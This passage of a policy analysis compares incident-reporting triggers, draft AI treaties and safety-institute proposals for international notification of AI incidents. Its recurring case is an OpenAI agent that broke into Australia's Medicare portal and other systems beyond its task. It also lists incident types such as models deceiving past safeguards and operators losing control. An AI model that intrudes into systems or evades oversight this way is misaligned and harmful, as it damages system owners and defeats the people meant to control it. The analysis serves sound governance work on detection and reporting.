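The comparison with current law is more reliable than the ten cases because anyone can check it against the legal texts. Gomez and Machado describe three patterns that cause rules to miss incidents when developers decide what to report.

Some rules require notification only after harm is confirmed. The clearest example is SB 53's treatment of weight theft, which is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury. The Canadian case raises a related difficulty, because a developer can see a worrying conversation but may be unable to see what the user does afterwards.

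Rules that apply to each event separately miss harm that builds up across many events. SB 53 measures catastrophic damage from "a single incident", and the EU's definition of a serious incident has no rule for combining smaller ones. A thousand minor failures of one model could therefore go unreported.

The last pattern is the use of legal terms that nobody can test quickly. To decide whether an incident breached EU obligations protecting fundamental rights, a company must work out which obligations apply and what would infringe them. A court can take months to do this, but an engineer with a deadline of days needs an agreed sign to look for, such as a sudden rise in a model's rejections of applicants from one group.

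### The Medicare breach under the eight criteria

No official body has classified the Medicare breach in this way, so the answers below are only an illustration. They are based on what OpenAI could have known on 12 August, by which time its security team had written up the intrusion.

| Criterion | Plausible answer | What depends on judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Yes, with high confidence | Very little |
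| 2. Scope | Civilian, so in scope | Very little |
| 3. Immediate danger | Probably no | Whether a developer controls an agent whose actions it hasn't noticed |
| 4. Pattern | Probably yes | Whether intrusions during different tasks share a cause |
| 5. Harm | Below severe | How to rate stolen credentials and internal files without patient records |
| 6. Spread | No for the portal alone, yes for the group | The answer to criterion 4 |
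| 7. Permanence | Probably no | Whether the copied files matter outside Australia |
| 8. Near miss | Uncertain | How much further the agent could have gone |

Criterion 3 is the first difficult point. In the test, the team found no loss of control over the coding agent because its developer could still have intervened. The same reasoning suggests no loss of control at OpenAI, which could presumably have stopped its training run. But the criterion requires a *confirmed* ability to intervene, and OpenAI took up to 54 days to learn that it had a reason to stop the run. An assessor who read "confirmed" strictly would escalate on this criterion.

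Harm is easier to rate. The theft of credentials and internal files could count as minor damage that is easy to repair, or as substantial damage that requires intervention, but the published facts make it hard to call severe.

The result then depends mostly on how incidents are grouped. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) counts four Australian government systems that an OpenAI model reached in June. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI later gave notice of a sixth government site. The Hugging Face breach followed in July, within the 90-day limit for grouping similar behaviour.

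If these incidents are assessed as a group, the harm occurred in both Australia and the United States, and criterion 6 leads to escalation. If the portal incident is assessed alone, it reaches criterion 8, where assessors would have to judge whether the agent could have gone from a statistics server to something much more serious, such as patient records. OpenAI found that the agent reached no patient records, but that doesn't establish whether it could have. If assessors decided that it could, the case would lead to an alert, since other companies' agents could fail in the same way. Otherwise, it would be discarded.

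In August, only OpenAI had enough information to see the group, and even in September Australian officials could have compared only the intrusions OpenAI told them about. The same problem arises across companies, because an inquiry that must rely on each company's own review can't easily check the pattern for itself. Anthropic, for example, told the Australian inquiry that a review of its own transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with the country's government systems, as Bot Mutiny also reported.

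### The same breach under four health-style questions

The health rules' flowchart is much shorter, with notification due after two yes answers out of four. Here is an AI version, again only as an illustration:

1. *Is the impact serious?* Probably not, although an intrusion into a government server could worry officials more than the stolen statistics would suggest.
2. *Is the event unusual or unexpected?* Yes. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) called it the first known instance of an AI agent hacking a government website. A security engineer might answer that the weakness itself was ordinary.
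3. *Is there a significant risk of similar incidents in other countries?* Yes by August, because OpenAI knew that its agents had also broken into Hugging Face.
4. *Is there a significant risk that other governments will restrict the product or the company?* This is hard to say. There was no product on sale to ban, but governments could have restricted the company in other ways.

Under the health-style test, two yes answers would make the breach notifiable even if its severity were still unsettled, because novelty counts directly. This is useful early on, since officials have the least basis for rating severity when they have never seen such an event before. It becomes less useful as incidents repeat. By the tenth intrusion of the same kind, the answer to question 2, on novelty, may be no, even though ten intrusions are more worrying than one. A combined rule could count either novelty or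 a repeated pattern, so that both the first case and the tenth would qualify.

The result of the shorter test still depends on who answers it. A company that considered each agent's behaviour separately could answer no to question 3, and the breach would then be one "yes" short of requiring notification.

### How broad should a trigger be?

A broad trigger catches more early warnings but may send the recipient more notices than it can read. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 AI incidents occur in a year and ten of them need action by several governments. A broad trigger catches nine of the ten and wrongly includes a tenth of the other 990. That produces 108 notices, and only one in 12 concerns an incident that needs action. A narrow trigger catches four of the ten and wrongly includes five others. Nearly half of its nine notices concern incidents that need action, but it misses six such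 incidents.

Whether it is worse to notify too often or too rarely depends on who receives the notice. If the notice goes in confidence to one technical office, as under the health rules, a false alarm takes a few hours of staff time. If it goes to every government at once, as under the nuclear convention, each unnecessary notice takes up many governments' time and may reveal a weakness that has not been fixed. A broad trigger therefore suits a system where a competent first recipient can filter reports, while a system that passes everything on is better served by a narrow one.

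The framework's separate alert outcome helps because a near miss can produce a technical warning without requiring a joint response from governments. The framework works less well for minor harm in two countries, which criterion 6 escalates. Many popular AI products operate in dozens of countries, so a small fault in one product could qualify within hours. A minimum severity would reduce the number of notices, provided assessors applied it to the whole group of incidents and not to each one. Criterion 8, by contrast, is too narrow. An agent's clumsy attempt to enter a minor system would not count as a severe near miss, although it might be an early sign of the behaviour that later led to the Hugging Face break-in.

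Applying a trigger also requires good information. Criterion 6 includes whether the affected country can cope, which nobody can judge reliably in the middle of an incident. Under the health rules, states assess 15 of their own capacities every year using 35 indicators. The proposal includes a similar template for AI, covering matters such as technical staff and the use of AI in critical infrastructure. Countries would complete it in advance, so that an office deciding whether to send help would already have some information about the affected country.

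### Harms that never stop

Some harms have no clear starting point from which a notification deadline could run. In 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, more than 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT did not necessarily cause these symptoms, since some people would have had them anyway. Anthropic researchers studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions in fewer than one in 1,000. Milder forms appeared in about one in 50 to one in 70.

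An event-based trigger works badly for ongoing harm from AI products used worldwide, because that harm has always crossed a border already. A rule that counts it must either stay triggered permanently, in which case governments will learn to ignore it, or treat the harm as normal and fail to trigger when it gets worse.

The team borrows its remedy from financial supervision. Banks lose money to fraud every day, so supervisors do not expect an emergency notice for each theft, but watch for losses that rise above an agreed tolerance. AI companies would first have to agree on what to count, because OpenAI's category of mental health signs and Anthropic's category of distorted beliefs overlap but differ. They would then have to measure the agreed categories continuously, since current figures come from one-off studies. Only then could governments decide how large an increase, over what period,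 requires notification.

This is a sensible way to detect change, but it has two weaknesses. A tolerance based on rates can miss growth in the number of people harmed. If ChatGPT's user base doubled and the rate stayed at 0.07%, more than a million people a week would show these signs, yet the rate would still be within the tolerance. Governments would therefore need a limit on the total as well. Better detection can also look like worsening harm, which would penalise the company that searches most carefully. A company that changes its method would have to run the old and new measurements side by side for a while, so that a regulator could tell whether harm had increased or the company had become better at detecting it.

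## What do plans for an AI agency and draft AI treaties say about incidents?

Under most plans for an international AI agency, the agency would send inspectors to look for forbidden work but would not have to pass on news of an incident. Draft AI treaties have the same gap. The most detailed one gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge a suspicion of cheating, but sets no deadline for warning a country whose systems an AI agent has entered. The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, proposes a deadline for incidents, but it applies to companies.

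### The IAEA's two jobs

People who call for an "IAEA for AI" are invoking an agency that does two very different things, one of which is inspection. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, and inspectors check that nobody has diverted any of it to make a bomb. If a state breaks the rules, the agency can refer it to the UN Security Council. According to AMC Insights (2026), the agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities.

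The other job is relaying accident notices under the 1986 convention. This involves no inspectors to guard against a government lying, so it works only if the government tells the truth.

The two jobs also have opposite rules on secrecy. Article VII of the IAEA's Statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets and other confidential information they learn at work, but the 1986 convention requires the agency to send the first notice of an accident to other states immediately. An AI agency modelled only on the inspectors would have to protect confidential information but would not have to warn anyone about incidents.

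When AI researchers cite the IAEA as a model, they mostly mean its inspections. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studies five security agreements for lessons about AI. It describes the IAEA's purpose as promoting peaceful nuclear energy, preventing proliferation and verifying compliance with the NPT, a description that omits accident notification. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* sorts proposals for new AI bodies into seven models by function, with separate models for enforcing rules and responding to emergencies.

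### Calls for an "IAEA for AI"

OpenAI made the comparison famous in May 2023, when three of its founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts". The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, soon supported the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The founders wanted an authority that could inspect the most capable systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how they used their models. These are all versions of the IAEA's first job, but the founders' post contained no duty to tell other governments about an accident.

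At the AI summit in India in February 2026, Altman again called for a body like the IAEA. Four months later, one of his company's agents entered Australia's Medicare portal. The IAEA's accident notices would have been a closer model for dealing with that event than its inspections.

In September 2026, AI leaders again called for an international institution. Koh and Walton (2026) replied in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that the leaders' warnings require urgent international legal efforts. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that constraints on frontier development can be verified, reported and independently audited.

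Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) deliberately depart from the IAEA model in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Their International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies. Governments would agree on minimum safety standards, each country's regulator would apply them to the companies there, and the organisation would check whether the regulator was doing its job. Countries in the scheme would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries specialised chips. This design keeps international inspectors out of AI laboratories in most cases, because governments with leading companies fear that inspectors would carry secrets away.

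Trager and colleagues compare their proposed organisation with the IAEA and two other institutions on seven features, including monitoring, enforcement and information gathering. Accident notification isn't one of the seven, and their summary and recommendations don't give the organisation a role in relaying reports of incidents.

Adding a duty to notify incidents would be fairly easy, because notification could become a condition of certification. A country whose regulator failed to share a serious incident report could then lose access to other countries' AI markets. Neither the health rules nor the nuclear convention has a penalty like that. Governments might hesitate to use it, though, since cutting off a country with leading AI companies would also hurt those companies' customers.

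Trager and colleagues base their design partly on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which already has accident notices. Under Annex 13 to the convention that created ICAO, the country where an aircraft crashes must notify the countries that registered, operated, designed and built it. The Medicare breach needed a notice in the other direction, from the maker's government to the country where the breach happened, because the maker knew about it first.

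### A treaty against superintelligence, article by article

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Its drafters call it an illustration and say many of its numbers are guesses. They also expect different treaties to cover different parts of the problem, so a missing incident clause may reflect the draft's scope more than an oversight. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, also at MIRI, made a related proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

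Article III creates an International Superintelligence Agency with a Director-General and a 15-member Executive Council. Article IV bans training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Governments must report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to the agency before the runs start, and may allow smaller runs freely.

No article deals with incidents as such. The nearest ones concern breaches of the treaty, or signs of a breach.

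| Article | What sets it off | Who tells whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| IV | A government discovers a training run above the limit | It tells the agency and halts the run | None |
| IX | Someone makes a discovery by accident that falls under restricted research | A national body collects the report and shares it with the agency | None |
| X | A person has evidence of a violation, or of another activity that poses a serious risk of human extinction | The person tells the agency or a government, anonymously if they wish | None |
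| X | The agency calls for an inspection of a suspected site, after a majority vote of the Executive Council | The government concerned must let inspectors in | 24 hours |
| XI | A government suspects another of breaking the treaty | It tells that government, the Director-General and the Executive Council, and the accused government replies | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to explain |
| XII | A government takes "protective action", such as sabotage or a military strike | It explains itself in a public statement | At the start, or as soon as security permits |

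The draft treaty's precise deadlines apply after someone has become suspicious. A government that learns of a forbidden training run in its own country must report it, but the draft sets no time limit. Governments writing a real treaty could borrow the 24-hour deadline from the health rules.

The draft's secrecy rules would cause more trouble. Article IV forbids the agency from sharing information about a training run that a government has declared, unless the run violates the treaty. If it does, the agency must give all parties enough information to judge the violation for themselves. Article XIII lets the agency inform governments or the public in detail if the Director-General thinks this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. The Director-General needs no government's consent and, unlike the head of the WHO, doesn't have to consult the government first. But this power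 appears in the article on testing models, so a government could argue that it covers only test results.

The draft would have banned OpenAI from training the kind of model involved in the Medicare breach if the run exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, as runs for frontier models do. If a smaller, permitted model had entered the portal during a declared run, the agency might well have noticed, because Article IV lets it monitor such runs and order a pause if a model shows worrying behaviour. But the draft's rules would have forbidden the agency to tell Australia, because breaking into a statistics website doesn't violate the treaty and is very unlikely to threaten human extinction.

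Australia could have tried to use Article XI, which would give the American government five days to explain itself. But Australia would first have had to suspect a break-in, and then present it as a concern about how the United States was carrying out the treaty. A better solution would be another exception in Article IV that lets the agency warn any country whose systems a monitored model has entered, whether or not the training was lawful.

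The draft's penalties could also discourage reports. If the Executive Council finds a violation, Article XI lets it call for sanctions, recommend protective action or require a country to give up AI hardware. The draft permits military strikes as a last resort. Article II presumes that anyone who trains above the limit without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A government that reports a forbidden run by one of its companies therefore supplies evidence against itself.

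Halting the run should help, since protective action must end once the activity stops, but the draft doesn't promise leniency to a government that comes forward. It offers much more to individuals. Article X cancels secrecy agreements that would silence whistleblowers, bans retaliation against them and their families, and requires governments to offer them asylum or humanitarian protection. Staying silent would therefore be riskier for a government, because an engineer who knew the facts could leave and tell the agency.

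### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier treaty proposals and offers a new one. Under its proposed treaty, developers could continue past a set threshold of computing power only under oversight. Public AI safety institutes would examine the models, and accredited private auditors could check each company's security and management. If the institutes judged a risk unacceptable, governments would have to ensure that the developer paused. Ideally, the researchers would also include military AI, but the nuclear convention's treatment of weapons suggests that this would be hard to negotiate.

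They call it crucial to establish procedures for reporting incidents, which would require companies to report harm caused by AI and allow citizens to do so. They want this done as part of the groundwork for a treaty. People may respond only to concrete harm, they argue, so reports could build political support for an agreement. The treaty's own list of provisions includes no duty for companies to report incidents to a regulator or for governments to report them to each other.

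The groundwork also omits much of what a reporting system needs. It covers harm but not near misses, and it doesn't specify a recipient, a deadline, a penalty for failing to report or which information should stay secret. Raising public awareness would require someone to publish at least part of the reports, but Scholefield and colleagues don't assign that task to anyone.

Parts of the treaty could still support an incident system. Auditors would assess whether a company manages its risks properly, so they could check that it had a working plan for reporting incidents. The safety institutes would oversee the audits as an international network and could learn of a dangerous fault before it harmed anyone. The treaty would need an added provision on what they should then tell one another.

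The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set their triggers by the size of a training run. The thresholds vary by a factor of 10,000:

- 10²¹ FLOP in a treaty by Miotti and Wasil that would create an organisation for monitoring, enforcement and research;
- 10²³ FLOP in Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, which would also ban runs above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP;
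- 10²⁴ FLOP in the plan by Trager and colleagues;
- 10²⁵ FLOP in the proposal of the campaign group PauseAI, which also considers a model's size and expected abilities.

These thresholds help to decide which models need checking, but they can't serve as triggers for incident notices because they take effect before or during training, whatever the model later does. An authority would have known from the size of the training run that the model behind OpenAI's agent deserved attention, but the threshold would not have alerted it when the agent entered the portal.

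The review compares the proposals on their thresholds, safety requirements and legal form. It then discusses five processes that they depend on: building scientific consensus, setting standards, auditing, verification and incentives. Incident notification is not one of them. One of the proposals might still contain a clause on it, but the clause was evidently not central enough for a careful comparison to include.

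### A framework convention with a later protocol

Some lawyers would begin with a broader treaty and leave the details for later. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, consider a framework convention on AI. Such a treaty sets shared goals and general duties, and creates a regular conference of its members. The members then negotiate more exact rules in separate agreements, called protocols, as they do under the UN's climate convention.

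Villalobos and Maas list "adequate emergency response measures" among the things an AI convention could require. They also mention networks of national contact points as one way to fill gaps in a vague treaty over time. They don't propose a duty to notify incidents, so they leave open what would trigger a notice, who would send it and how quickly, what would stay secret, who would warn the public and what would happen to a government that failed to notify. A later protocol could settle these questions.

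*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs and colleagues, 2024) suggests a protocol on AI's risks to public safety, with a council for political decisions, a scientific commission, an agency to set standards and monitor compliance, a joint research laboratory and a way to settle disputes. The outline doesn't give any of these bodies the task of receiving incident notices, though the agency could presumably do it.

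Relying on a later protocol could mean waiting a long time. Villalobos and Maas list how long after the parent treaty some well-known follow-up agreements came into force:

| Parent convention | Later agreement | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Kyoto Protocol | 11 years |
| Climate change | Paris Agreement | 22 years |
| Biological diversity | Cartagena Protocol | 10 years |
| Biological diversity | Nagoya Protocol | 21 years |
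| Protection of the ozone layer | Montreal Protocol | 4 months |

If an AI convention came into force in 2028 and its notification protocol took 10 to 22 years, the duty would begin between 2038 and 2050. The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can move faster, but the four-month gap makes it look easier than it was, because negotiators needed more than two years after concluding the parent treaty to agree on the protocol.

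Membership is a further difficulty. Most protocols are open only to states that have joined the parent convention, so a government that objected to another part of an AI convention couldn't sign up for notification alone. A government could also join the convention but not the protocol. Either way, the protocol might lack the countries where the leading developers are based.

Villalobos and Maas suggest two remedies for delay. A convention could name the protocols that governments must negotiate and set dates for them. It could also be a hybrid, with exact duties from the start where governments already agree and vaguer ones elsewhere. Their example is the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, which has detailed rules on transport but left liability to a later protocol.

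Under Article 13 of the Basel Convention, if an accident during the shipment or disposal of waste is likely to endanger people or the environment in other countries, the parties must ensure that those countries hear of it immediately. This duty is in the main treaty, so it applied from the beginning. Article 17 of the Cartagena Protocol, on living modified organisms, similarly requires a government to notify countries that an accidental release could affect, but it took effect ten years after the parent convention. The comparison is a good reason for anyone who wants a framework convention on AI to put notification in the first text, as in Basel.

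### The Strategic Foresight Group's 72 hours

The Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026), launched in Geneva on 6 July, comes closest of these plans to setting an incident deadline. It proposes a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks covering four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of human control. National rules would still differ but would share a set of minimum safeguards. The report does not call for a central world regulator, as ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026) explains.

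According to the Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report* (2026), the group recommends mandatory reporting of serious AI safety incidents within about 72 hours. An article about the report that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished from Forbes, *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), lists what could count as a serious incident:

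- someone copies a model's weights without permission;
- an AI system carries out a cyberattack on its own and causes harm;
- safeguards against biological misuse fail;
- a model gets past safety measures by deception;
- a model behaves outside its intended limits;
- its operators lose control to a significant degree.

This list is much broader than California's. It makes the theft of weights reportable before anyone is hurt, and it would probably have covered the Medicare breach under both the second and fifth items. If the 72 hours had started with OpenAI's internal write-up of 12 August, the report would have been due on 15 August, 26 days before the company sent its email. The fifth item may be too broad, though, because models behave in unintended ways all the time, and if a company reported every case, the serious ones would be hard to find.

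This rule makes companies responsible for reporting, investigating and fixing serious problems, but the article doesn't specify which authority they should notify or what that authority should do next. A company could therefore comply by notifying California within three days, even if nobody informed Australia.

The precedents also give only loose support for the 72-hour figure. The article claims that about 72 hours would match practice in aviation, nuclear power and public health, and that these industries didn't wait for international treaties. But the health rules reach 72 hours only if assessment time is included, and the nuclear convention sets no deadline in hours. Both are binding international instruments, so they are better evidence for a treaty than against one.

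A different part of the plan could carry information across borders. Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) lists an International AI Incident Reporting Exchange among the compact's five parts. The exchange would cover near misses, safety failures, newly discovered vulnerabilities and the findings of red teams, the testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses. This scope is broader than that of any reporting law now in force. According to ICT4Peace, the group's president, Sundeep Waslekar, made a more modest suggestion at the launch, that countries could agree to maintain a register of dangerous incidents.

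Governments might use an exchange to warn one another within hours, while a register could be an archive that they update once a year. The published descriptions don't specify who would have to contribute, how soon, who could read the entries or when the public would be told. They also don't set a penalty for failing to report. The compact's insurance scheme might put some pressure on companies, because insurers could refuse to cover a company that had hidden an incident, but a government that withheld a report would lose nothing.

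### Should notification be part of a wider treaty?

The best argument for putting notification in a wider treaty is that inspectors make staying silent riskier. In the earlier example, a government loses 100 by notifying and 150 if others discover an incident it hid, so it does better by staying silent unless the chance of discovery exceeds two thirds. Suppose employees would reveal 30% of hidden incidents, and inspectors with access to company records would find half of the rest. Inspections would then raise the chance of discovery from 30% to 65%. That is still just below two thirds, but a small amount of help for governments that report, worth 10 on the same scale, would make notifying the better choice.

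A wider treaty can also supply that help, along with penalties, while a short treaty about incident notices can offer countries little in return. The plan by Trager and colleagues offers access to markets, and other proposals would share AI's benefits with countries that comply.

However, inspectors find incidents only if they look at the right records at the right time. According to AMC Insights, the IAEA carries out just over two verification activities per facility a year on average. That may be enough to notice missing uranium, because it will still be missing at the next visit. But an AI agent can break into a server in one night, and if the company deletes its logs before the next visit, the inspectors may find nothing. The *Tentative Draft* would have inspectors or instruments at large computing sites continuously, but mainly to check how companies use their chips. To find incidents,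 inspectors would also need to see what the agents had done.

Combining the two jobs can even make governments less willing to report, because a notice could serve as evidence that they broke a treaty. If the loss from notifying in the example rises from 100 to 1,000 and the extra penalty for concealment stays at 50, a government that gets no help for reporting does better by staying silent unless the chance of discovery is above 95%. A wider treaty would therefore need a rule that a prompt and honest notice reduces the penalty, or that other governments may not use the notice as evidence.

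Supporters of a stand-alone convention argue first that governments could agree on one quickly. The Early Notification Convention was in force six months after Chernobyl. Government experts drafted it in about four weeks that summer, starting from the IAEA's voluntary guidelines. Governments could move quickly because the treaty required little of them. It did not provide for inspectors or limit reactors.

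An article in Just Security makes a similar case for AI, prompted by the sexualised images that people made with Grok. It calls for incident notification agreements between two or more countries, like those for nuclear hotlines. These agreements would need no new treaty body, and the article warns that the alternative is a wait like the "decade-long ratification arc" that created the IAEA. This exaggerates how long ratification took, since the agency's Statute came into force nine months after governments approved it in October 1956. Agreeing on what the agency should do took longer, and would probably be the hard part for AI too.

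The United States and the Soviet Union, though rivals, made a two-country agreement of this kind in 1971. Each agreed to notify the other immediately of any accident that might set off one of its nuclear weapons, and the agreement took effect the day they signed it. It required them to report weapons accidents, which the 1986 convention left optional. A similar agreement between the United States and China would include the home governments of most frontier developers but leave out countries like Australia, where the damage may occur.

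A stand-alone convention can also attract governments that reject inspection. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the NPT, but all three have joined the Early Notification Convention. If the convention had required NPT membership, these three nuclear-armed states would probably have joined neither. Similarly, a government might refuse to let foreign inspectors into its companies' data centres but be willing to warn a neighbour about an AI agent that has escaped human control.

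Under such a simple arrangement, nobody checks whether states comply. Russia belongs to the nuclear convention, but its membership didn't lead to an explanation of the ruthenium cloud. A stand-alone AI convention would have the same weakness.

The negotiators of 1986 could also rely on the IAEA, which was 29 years old and could start passing on notices at once. The *Tentative Draft* creates a new agency because, according to its notes, no international body of that kind exists for AI. Governments that wanted a stand-alone convention would have to ask an existing organisation to pass on notices, or send them directly to one another until they had agreed on an organisation.

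Governments could still write the convention so that inspectors would be useful later. The simplest way would be to require companies to keep records of their agents' actions for several years, which governments could accept without letting foreign officials into laboratories. If governments later agreed on inspections, inspectors could check old notices against these records. A government deciding today whether to stay silent about an incident would have to consider that possibility.

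## What could the safety institutes and the UN scientific panel do with incident reports?

Government safety institutes could turn incident reports into tests for other companies' models, and the UN's scientific panel could look for patterns across countries. Neither is currently responsible for receiving reports. Most of the institutes can't require companies to submit them, which is the main weakness of a 2026 proposal for the institutes to exchange incident data within 48 hours.

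### The institutes' network and its new name

An AI safety institute is a government office that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members.

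The group took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Hersey and Yoo (2025) reported in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* that a draft document called the change a "re-focus" of the group's priorities. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names that year.

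The Network's joint work is better evidence than its new name that it focuses on measurement and evaluation. Its members have published a list of agreed practices and open questions on automated testing, which the American standards agency NIST announced in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. At a meeting in Seoul in 2026, they presented their first guidance document, written for independent evaluators. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the guidance, which covers how to choose a benchmark, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and keep proper logs. The members plan to agree on further practices, especially for testing agents.

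When governments agreed in May 2024 to build the Network, Britain announced that the partners would monitor AI harms and safety incidents as well as share information about models. That aim seems to have faded, since Britain's accounts of the 2025 and 2026 meetings describe a group that measures and evaluates AI, and neither mentions incidents. No published text appears to make the Network responsible for collecting incident reports or passing them on.

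### From an incident report to a test

The institutes could still make incident reports more useful by turning them into tests. If one institute received OpenAI's full account of the Medicare breach, its staff could build a mock website with similar restrictions, ask an agent to find a statistic behind them, and count how often the agent tried to get round them. The other institutes could then run the same test on models from other companies. Sharing the test would pass on the main lesson of the incident without revealing the flaw in the Australian server.

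In a paper summarised by AISI, Canada's institute recommends that evaluators be open about a test's purpose and methods but withhold details that could help someone misuse a model, such as successful ways round its safeguards. Governments could divide an incident report in the same way.

Building and running such a test would probably take weeks. It could help developers prevent the next incident, but it would come too late for the owner of a server that an agent is already attacking.

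### The Grok images

A scandal over AI-generated images prompted the proposal to give the institutes a faster role. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* describes how Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began producing thousands of sexualised images an hour in December 2025 of people who had not consented, including children. Users uploaded photographs of real people and told Grok to "undress" them.

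Governments reacted within days, in different ways. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation, and French authorities widened an existing inquiry and raided the Paris offices of X, the social network on which Grok runs. India demanded compliance reports. Brazil's chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop the images or face legal action. The European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok, and California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter.

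xAI responded by blocking the images in places where they were illegal, so users elsewhere could go on making them. The article blames a lack of infrastructure, not a lack of political will, because no regulator could act outside its own territory and no channel existed for acting together. It calls this an easy case, since no country protects child sexual abuse material as free expression.

However, the episode is a stronger argument for a joint response than for faster notification. The images were circulating on a public social network, so governments could learn about them from the news. National laws also differed, and a notice from Indonesia would not have made sexualised images of adults illegal in a country that allowed them. Sharing data could have helped regulators in a smaller way, by letting them compare what xAI had privately told each of them about its filters and the number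 of images.

The Medicare breach, which happened after the article appeared, is a better argument for a deadline, because one company had the facts for at least 29 days before it told the government concerned.

### Incident data within 48 hours

Just Security's proposal has two parts, which governments would pursue at the same time.

- *A standing rapid response network.* The institutes of Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, India and Canada would join with China. Whenever an AI harm affected more than one country, they would be bound to send one another data about it within 24 to 48 hours.
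- *Notification agreements.* Major economies would conclude these in pairs or larger groups. When a regulator in one country identified a systemic harm, its counterparts would have a legal duty to respond as far as their domestic powers allowed. The agreements could also set a minimum response that every signatory was able to give.

The agreements would need no new treaty body and could take effect within months. The existing Network would set up the notification system, provided it properly integrated China's counterpart, the China AI Development and Safety Network. The OECD's AI principles, which more than 50 countries have adopted, would serve as a basis for countries to recognise each other's safety assessments. Governments could later build an agency like the IAEA on these arrangements.

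The list adds India and China to the Network's members but leaves out Australia, France, Kenya and South Korea. France could take part through the EU, but Australia would have been outside the system when an American company's agent entered the Australian Medicare portal.

If Australia had belonged, its AI Safety Institute would have had 48 hours to share what it knew after hearing about the breach on 19 September, nine days after OpenAI's email. The other institutes would have heard by 21 September, three days before the prime minister told the public. If the 48 hours had started on 15 September, when Services Australia confirmed the weakness, they would have known a week before the public did. Either would have been a small improvement compared with the 97 days between the intrusion and the announcement, because most of that delay came before any government knew.

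The proposal doesn't specify when the 24 to 48 hours begin, who decides that a harm has crossed a border, or what the "incident data" must contain. Its trigger requires a harm, so it wouldn't cover near misses. It also doesn't describe the minimum response. That could be asking a company to keep its records, as the Commission ordered X to do, since most governments could do at least that.

An AI agreement could model its contact points on those of the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which the article mentions. The convention's members keep offices open at all hours to help one another with investigations. Australia and the United States both belong to it, so Australian police could have used that channel to ask for help in preserving OpenAI's logs, but only if they had known about the breach and had a possible crime to investigate. The AI agreement could add a duty to report incidents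 without being asked, which the cybercrime system lacks.

### Who could bind the institutes?

An institute is part of a government and normally cannot commit its country to a treaty by itself. The institutes could quickly sign a memorandum promising to share data, but a member that broke it would probably not have breached international law. The governments themselves would have to agree to a binding commitment. A binding duty with "no new treaty body" would therefore still require a treaty, but one without a secretariat, and a short treaty could take effect on signature.

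Making sure that the institutes have anything to send is harder. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a summary of an expert meeting held in December 2025, explains that governments designed the institutes to give technical support, not to supervise companies. AI companies voluntarily let the institutes examine models before release, and giving the institutes enforcement powers would damage that relationship. Regulators can compel companies to provide information but often lack the skills to understand it, and few formal arrangements connect regulators to the institutes.

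The EU is the clearest exception, because its AI Office can demand information from companies and may share it with foreign regulators under a confidentiality arrangement. The EU could promise to share this information within 48 hours, at least with countries that have such an arrangement. The promise would cover only what reaches the AI Office, and Herbosch doubts that companies will have to report every future incident like the Hugging Face breach.

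The United States is in a much weaker position, although OpenAI and Anthropic are based there. The American institute belongs to NIST, which sets standards and does not regulate AI companies. Reports under California's law go to a state office that doesn't have to pass them to the federal government. If the American institute signed a binding agreement today, it could be required to share reports within 48 hours but never receive them.

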